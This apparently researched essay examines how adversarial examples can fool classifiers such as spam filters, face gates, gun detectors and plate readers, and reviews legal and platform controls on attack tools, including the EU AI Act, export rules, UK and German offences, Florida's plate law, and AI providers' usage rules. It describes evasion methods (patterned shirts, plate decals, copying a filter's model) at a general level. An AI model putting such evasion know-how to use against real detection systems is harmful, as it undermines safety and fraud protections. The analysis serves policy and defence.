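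For a spam filter, the formula favours a robust model, because a large share of incoming mail is hostile. If a tenth of it were adversarial, a filter that is 95% accurate could give up 9.5 points of accuracy for robustness. The better argument against a robust model is that a filter has other layers. In one of the case studies, researchers copied a commercial filter's model using information that the product wrote into emails, and built attacks that got past the real one. Raff and colleagues say no further safeguard was needed because the rest of the system still worked. That seems too relaxed to me, since leaving the information out of the emails would easily have denied attackers feedback. But that fix also supports their main point, because it doesn't involve a robust model.

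Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and banks, which face attackers with more money and patience, so a border agency can't use their paper as a reason to ignore robustness. But a border gate already has most of the safeguards they recommend. The traveller gets few attempts and never sees a score, and the passport's chip stores the photograph with a digital signature. A realistic mask is the more plausible threat, so I would spend money on depth sensors and tests for a live person before adversarial training.

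Some schools and public buildings use software that looks for guns in camera footage. A missed gun could be just as deadly whether or not a printed pattern caused the miss, so the total number of misses matters most, and a model made more robust to attacks may well increase it. Such a model may also raise more false alarms. At one picture a second, an extra false alarm in every hundred pictures would mean 864 more a day, and staff would soon stop responding. An attacker also doesn't need to fool the software, because keeping the gun under a coat hides it from the camera.

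The usual safeguards are weak here too. Human review catches only false alarms, and there is no second attempt after a miss. An operator is better off treating the camera as one layer of security alongside controlled entrances and people who know what to do. The maker faces a wider risk, because one pattern could work at every site that uses its model. Raff and colleagues include companies that supply models to others among their exceptions, and regard robust training as one of the few workable defences for products that attackers can buy and take apart.

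### What the rules require

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance. It identifies adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing as three defences against evasion attacks that have held up. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that no sufficiently small change to the image would alter the result. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, this guarantee typically covers only changes too small for a person to notice, so it offers little protection against a printed pattern. The taxonomy is most useful to operators as a checklist of questions for suppliers.

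Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding and requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that makers must address "where appropriate", but sets no numerical minimum for a model's performance under attack. The duty falls mainly on the provider, usually the company that makes the system. The provider must also tell buyers what accuracy, robustness and security to expect, so a city buying cameras can ask for those results. The city's own duties include following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

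The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Operators should check the current legal text for the date that applies to them.

Many systems fall outside Article 15 whatever the date. The list of high-risk uses includes cameras that identify people at a distance, such as those that compare passers-by with a watchlist. It excludes checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, so a gate that compares travellers with their own passports may not be covered. The list doesn't include spam filters or mention weapon detection by name.

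## Can laws and access rules slow the spread of the tools?

Governments and companies can try to make attack tools harder to get by restricting exports, punishing people who make or supply the tools, banning finished goods such as number-plate covers, or removing products from websites. The value of a control depends on which tools it reaches, whether anyone can enforce it, how much it burdens people who use the same tools legitimately, and whether it reduces attacks. For nearly every control, there is little evidence on that last point.

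### Export controls

The United States restricts exports of sensitive software through its Export Administration Regulations, but eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts most published software. Software counts as published if the public can get it, for example from an open website, and pass it on without restriction. The Linux Foundation, which hosts ART, says in *The EAR and Open Source Software* that all its projects meet this test. CleverHans and Foolbox are just as public, so the US rules almost certainly don't apply to any of the three. The foundation says EU export rules have a similar exclusion.

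The exemption has exceptions, which show that a government can control code even after somebody has posted it. Some encryption software stays under the rules, as do files ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. A government could copy the second exception and control ready-to-print patterns that defeat a particular camera, while leaving general toolkits alone. That would target the publications that probably help attackers most. But a pattern is a picture that anyone can copy or photograph, and an export rule does little to stop a supplier from passing one to a thief in the same city.

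The United States and its partners have already tried to control hacking tools through export rules. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and technology with military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", which is software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They had good reason to act. In joint comments to the US government, the digital-rights group EFF and others (2015) cited extensive evidence that exports of surveillance technology to repressive governments had facilitated human-rights abuses.

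The controls covered the systems that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the software itself, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US export-control agency, explained when it proposed its version. Under that proposal, Americans would usually have needed a licence to share related know-how with a foreigner, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. An engineer who had found a flaw might therefore have needed permission to explain it to a colleague abroad.

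Security researchers objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a researcher at Dartmouth College, told the agency that its wording was "overbroad, vague" and would harm American companies that defend computers. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes vocal protest across the technology sector. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported that by late July 2015, two months after publishing the proposal, officials had said they would write a new one.

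The United States then renegotiated the controls themselves, and in 2017 the members agreed to exclude technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the revised controls as an interim rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The rule lets exporters send many controlled items to most countries without a licence, but DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls this exception "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow range of exports.

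The first version of the rule placed a heavy burden on defenders. The revised version depends on why people share something, which is harder to check than what they share. It is also hard to tell whether the controls have prevented abuse, because there is little public evidence when a company abandons a sale.

Even the revised controls would probably miss adversarial examples. A shirt printed with an adversarial pattern can cause a camera's software to return a wrong answer, but the software still runs as its makers wrote it. The shirt doesn't take data from the camera or make the software run the wearer's instructions.

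### Offences for making or supplying attack tools

Within a country, criminal law can also apply to people who make or pass on a tool. The main model for such laws is the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty. The table compares its Article 6 with section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act and section 202c of the German Criminal Code.

| Law | What it covers | Dual-use tools |
|---|---|---|
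| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Devices, programs and passwords | Covered only if designed or adapted primarily for an offence, and intended for one |
| UK, section 3A | Any article, including programs and data | Covered if the supplier intends criminal use or believes it is likely |
| Germany, section 202c | Programs and passwords | Covered only if the program's purpose is an offence |

The treaty's word "primarily" protects most testing tools, and Article 6 also exempts authorised testing. ART should therefore fall outside the article even if a criminal later downloads it.

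The British offence is potentially wider because a person commits it by supplying an article in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime, whatever its designer intended. Anyone who posts a hacking tool publicly might expect at least one criminal to use it. Under their guidance, prosecutors therefore consider, among other things, whether people widely use the tool for legitimate purposes and whether it is sold through legitimate channels. This leaves developers partly dependent on prosecutors' judgement. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, as in Germany.

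Germany's offence caused alarm when it took effect in 2007. The developer of KisMAC, a program for finding wireless networks, stopped work on it because of the new law, and programmers elsewhere continued it. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints from people who worked with such tools. It held that the offence covers a program only if the developer meant it for crime and that intention is visible in the program itself or in how the developer distributes it. A program isn't covered merely because a criminal could use it. The ruling removed much of the risk for testers, but it also means that the offence hardly applies to a general toolkit.

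These offences all depend on the tool being meant for another crime, such as getting into a computer without permission. A fraudster who uses a mask to fool the camera and unlock somebody else's phone gets access to the data on it, so a person who knowingly sold the mask for that purpose could be guilty in Britain. Germany's Section 202c covers only programs and passwords, so it would not cover the mask.

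Computer-crime laws cover impersonation much better than dodging, because someone who wears a patterned shirt past a shop's camera doesn't get access to anything. The closest British offence is an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" that is meant to impair a program or the reliability of data. A prosecutor could argue that the shirt makes the camera's records unreliable, but would have to persuade a court that walking past a camera is such an act. The same reasoning could criminalise hiding from a camera under an umbrella.

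Fraud law better fits the frauds that have occurred. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to make or supply an article, including a program or data, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud. That should cover a service that animates stolen photographs to get past a bank's face check, whether or not it uses adversarial machine learning. Enforcement is still difficult when the seller is abroad.

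### Florida's law on number plates

Florida's law controls the finished product instead of the software. The state House passed it 115–0, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. Previously, obscuring a licence plate was a traffic infraction with a base fine of $60. The table shows the new offences and their maximum penalties, as given in the Florida House of Representatives' *Offenses Involving Motor Vehicles* (2025).

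| Offence | Section | Maximum jail term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly altering or obscuring a plate | 320.061 | 60 days | $500 |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | 320.262 | 60 days | $500 |
| Making, selling or distributing one | 320.262 | 1 year | $1,000 |
| Using one to help commit a crime or escape | 320.262 | 5 years | $5,000 |

Florida Statutes' *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) defines a device in four parts. Two cover gadgets that swap plates or flip them out of sight. The other two cover anything designed to interfere with a plate's "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability", or with the ability to record it. The device must be "manual, electronic, or mechanical" and meant for installation on a vehicle.

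The older rule, section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes, forbids attaching any covering or "other material" on or around a license plate if it interferes with the plate in the same ways (*Unlawful to alter motor vehicle registration certificates, license plates*, 2025).

### Does it reach a decal that people can read through?

Benn Jordan's decal adds small dots to a licence plate but leaves it readable to people. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* reports that the plate is legible even in the camera's own picture, but the software often fails to recognise it as a plate and so doesn't log it. The article concludes that the Florida law is broad enough to cover the decal.

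That is probably right for a driver who uses one. A decal is plainly "other material", and a plate that the software can't find is less detectable in the ordinary sense of the word. A defence lawyer could answer that the camera did record the plate and only the software failed. The lawyer could also argue that "detectability", listed with legibility and viewing angle, refers to what a camera can capture and not to how a model processes the image. No Florida court had decided what counts as an obstruction under section 320.061 when Marsey advised the state's police chiefs on the new penalties in *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes*.

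The law is less clear for sellers, because the offences for making and selling are all in section 320.262 and apply only to a "device". A judge might not regard a sticker as a manual, electronic or mechanical device. If it is one, it doesn't have to work, because the definition depends on what the maker designed it to do. A useless decal could therefore be illegal to sell, even though a driver who stuck it on a plate would not be interfering with anything under section 320.061.

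Section 320.262 doesn't cover patterned clothing or the software used to design a decal, since an image file can't be installed on a car. But it may be too broad for researchers, because it has no exception for authorised testing like the one in Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. A camera company that prints a decal to test its own product could be breaking the law by possessing it.

The law is also hard to enforce against drivers. A police officer in a passing car is unlikely to notice a clear decal, and the plate reader may have no record of the plate. To convict a driver under section 320.061, a prosecutor would have to show that the decal interferes with detection or recording, which could mean testing it on the kind of camera the police use.

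### The confusion over plate frames

Most of the trouble so far has involved ordinary plate frames, which car dealers often fit without asking the buyer. Many of them cover the state's slogan or part of its name. Section 320.061 applied to "any feature or detail" of the plate, so some police officers concluded that using the frames was now a crime. The same wording had been in the statute for years, but a mistake mattered less when the penalty was a $60 fine.

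On 12 December 2025, the head of Florida's motor-vehicle department told all police agencies that license plate frames were legal if they left the plate number and registration sticker visible. The memo, *Obscured License Plates* (Kerner, 2025), also allowed a frame to cover part of the text at the top, as long as an officer could still tell which state had issued the plate. Two days later, police in Davie arrested a 40-year-old man under the state's new license plate law. They later released him and apologised (Local 10, *Confusion over new Florida license plate law leads to mistaken arrest*, 2025; FOX 35 Orlando, *South Florida police department apologizes to man for 'invalid' arrest*). *The hubbub over license plate frames in Florida* (Jacksonville Today, 2025) reports that police across the state planned to give many first-time offenders a warning.

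Even a frame that did break the law would rarely have justified taking the driver to jail. Marsey cites a 2012 appeal ruling, on a version of the statute with the same substance, that officers could make such an arrest only if they had been present when the driver put the cover on. Otherwise, they could only issue a citation.

A vague plate law also gives the police a reason to stop people. Tamara Lave, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Local 10 that the law lets them "stop just about anybody". Marsey describes two earlier cases that support this concern, from 1997 and 2019, in which officers stopped cars over a license plate frame and found evidence of other crimes. The courts excluded the evidence because the frames were legal and the stops were improper.

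In March 2026 a driver challenged section 320.061, a Florida license plate law, in federal court. The driver's law firm, Ticket Toro, argues that the section is so vague that it violates the constitutional right to due process, according to SlashGear's *Lawsuit Could See Florida License Plate Law Declared Unconstitutional*. The firm told News4JAX that counties enforced the law differently and that it also wanted citations and arrests removed from drivers' records (*Florida law challenged in federal court after drivers face criminal charges*). On 8 May it asked the court to immediately stop enforcement against harmless frames. Ten days later the court had not set a hearing, according to the firm's own press release, which is one-sided (Ticket Toro, 2026).

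By then the Florida Legislature had already rewritten the law. Its *An act relating to transportation* (2026), which the governor approved in April, took effect on 1 October 2026. WFTV's *These new Florida laws are now in effect* (2026) reported that drivers could keep their frames if the number and sticker stayed visible. The new law settles the argument about most frames in future, but it doesn't help people the police had already ticketed.

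The amendment in the Florida Legislature's *SB 488* (2026) narrows both sections to the plate number and the registration sticker, but keeps the words about detectability and recording. It therefore did not make decals legal, and a decal over the number is in much the same position as before.

A patterned frame that leaves the number uncovered, like Kalidasu and Ganapathy's, may now be in a better legal position. Under the new text, using a frame or decorative border is not an offence if it doesn't "obscure the visibility" of the number or sticker. Read literally, that permits a computed pattern on the frame, even one designed to defeat a plate reader. A court might read the exception more narrowly, and it covers only use, so a seller could still be at risk. The legislature seems to have had in mind frames that display the names of football teams and car dealers, and may have unintentionally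 exempted one of the more promising designs.

### Has the Florida law had any effect?

The available figures measure enforcement, so they don't show whether drivers are hiding their plates less. Local 10 (2024) reports that Florida police wrote 893 tickets for unlawful plate alterations in 2024 up to late November, before the law changed, or about 83 a month. Of those tickets, 702 were in three South Florida counties. The Miami Herald's *Is your license plate frame illegal* (2026) cites a report that police ticketed about 1,000 people between October 2025 and March 2026, or more than 180 a month.

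The two counts may not cover the same violations, since the earlier one included painted and vinyl-wrapped plates. The later count also doesn't separate frames from tinted covers or decals. If most of the tickets were for frames, the increase reflects the confusion more than any success against people avoiding cameras. A better test would compare how often plate readers missed passing cars before and after the law, but that would require a separate count of the cars.

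The offences for sellers might matter more than the fines for drivers, because one seller can supply thousands of people. A shop in Miami can't easily ignore a possible year in jail, but a seller in another country can, and a driver with a file of the pattern can print it at home.

### Jammers and false GPS signals

Bans on jammers are clearer, because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to transmit on the frequencies that GPS uses. US law forbids people to make, import, sell or use jammers, with narrow exceptions, mainly for the federal government. It also forbids transmitting without authorisation and deliberately interfering with authorised radio signals, so using a GPS spoofer is illegal even if its owner built it from legal parts. This approach suits dual-use equipment because it keeps general-purpose radios legal for students and engineers but bans harmful transmissions, whatever software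 produces them.

The ban also restricts researchers, who have to test in shielded rooms or get permission, as the Texas group did at White Sands. It doesn't cover an app that feeds a phone game a false position, because the app transmits nothing.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces these rules, has imposed some large penalties. In 2013 it proposed a fine of almost $32,000 for the driver whose jammer had disturbed Newark airport. In 2016 it fined a Chinese retailer $34.9 million for marketing 285 models of jammer to American customers. But a fine is harder to collect from a company abroad, and other sellers can offer the same products.

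Enforcement also tends to catch people whose jamming disrupts someone else's systems. The driver in the Newark case wanted to hide from his employer, and investigators found him because he had interfered with an airport. A driver who jams only the tracker in his own van on an empty road is far less likely to get caught. The jamming along the Mexican border suggests that the ban hasn't stopped organised smugglers. The ban may still deter those with something to lose, such as haulage companies, but the number of fines doesn't measure how many it has deterred.

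### Code hosts, shops and AI providers

Private companies can act much faster than a legislature. In March 2021, for example, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed a working exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email software while criminals were attacking unpatched servers. Researchers complained that the removal protected a product of Microsoft, which owns GitHub. GitHub then revised its policy and now explicitly allows dual-use security research, including exploits, but forbids using the site to directly support attacks that cause technical harm. It can also restrict dual-use code in rare cases of widespread abuse.

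That policy leaves ART, CleverHans and Foolbox alone, since nobody has shown that criminals are using them in an active campaign. Removing them would achieve little, because anyone with a copy may post another. It would also cut off a company's testers from their usual source of updates, while barely affecting an attacker who has an old copy.

Shops have more control over physical goods. In 2023, Amazon stopped sales of the Flipper Zero, a pocket device that reads and imitates radio signals such as those of door cards, under its rules against card-skimming devices. The maker kept selling it on its own website. A shop's ban mostly adds inconvenience, which may deter an impulse buyer but not a burglar planning a job. It can also remove useful products along with harmful ones, because a shop has little reason to examine each case closely.

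For clothing patterned to fool detectors, a rule against false advertising could help more than a ban. The rule could require sellers to state which detectors they tested a garment on and how often it failed. Honest buyers would then know whether to rely on it, but thieves could use the same information.

AI providers have a different kind of control, because their assistants can write the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid using their models for malicious hacking, though they allow some security work. But a request to make a classifier fail is the same whether the user wants to test it or practise on a surrogate for someone else's camera. The assistants that wrote Kalidasu and Ganapathy's code were helping researchers test open-source software, so that case doesn't show how an assistant would treat a user who announced a plan to avoid the police, though an attacker would have no reason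 to announce one.

If providers refused every request involving adversarial examples, they would obstruct students and testers, and attackers could switch to a model they run themselves. Providers could instead refuse only to help defeat a named product when the user lacks its maker's permission. They can also look for patterns across an account, such as repeated questions about getting stolen identity documents past a face check. This monitoring should work better against fraud services than against hobbyists, since a fraud service handles many victims and its purpose is easier to infer from its requests.

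### What incident reports could add

Legislators and companies are setting these rules without knowing how often people use the tools. They could learn from incident reports whether frauds depend on animated photographs, masks or computed patterns, and so which of these to control. They could also learn whether a control worked if reporting continued after it took effect.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report only serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A shop camera's failure to detect a thief in a patterned shirt is unlikely to qualify, even if it happens every week. Companies can report smaller cases through MITRE's reporting site, but doing so is voluntary.

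Aviation offers a partial solution. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator normally doesn't penalise accidental violations that pilots report. A similar programme for cameras and face checks could accept reports from operators and publish only the method, the type of system and the outcome. It should withhold attack patterns that work, so that attackers can't copy them.

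Reporting also poses a privacy risk, because a company investigating a missed face may want to keep footage that it would otherwise delete. Police departments could start much more simply, by recording on each Florida ticket whether the object was a frame, a tinted cover, a flipping device or a decal.

### Privacy and protest

Some people have good reasons to avoid cameras. Plate-reader networks record where ordinary drivers go, and nearly all of those drivers have done nothing wrong. In *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025), Ban the Cams objects to the plate law because it extends surveillance. According to Carscoops, the repair-rights advocate Louis Rossmann argued that the law criminalises tools that challenge surveillance even when a person can still identify the car.

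There is still a strong case for readable plates. A driver who hits a cyclist and leaves may be identifiable only by the plate, and the state has long required cars to display one. But a law can keep plates readable to witnesses without keeping them detectable by automatic plate readers. If Florida banned only things that make a plate hard for a person to read, witnesses and patrol officers could still read plates, and Jordan's decal would be legal. Toll operators would have more unpaid crossings, and the police would miss some stolen cars. Or the state could keep the ban and require the police to delete, within a few days, records of cars they aren't looking for, which would give honest drivers less reason to hide their plates from the readers.

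Clothing differs from license plates because people don't have to display an identifying number in public. Some places restrict masks at demonstrations, but a patterned shirt doesn't cover the face. A ban on such shirts would require the police to decide which patterns are meant to fool a detector, and they would probably make more mistakes than they did with plate frames. The people most likely to be stopped would be demonstrators making a political statement. If a burglar wears such a shirt, a court can punish the burglary without proof of what the pattern does.
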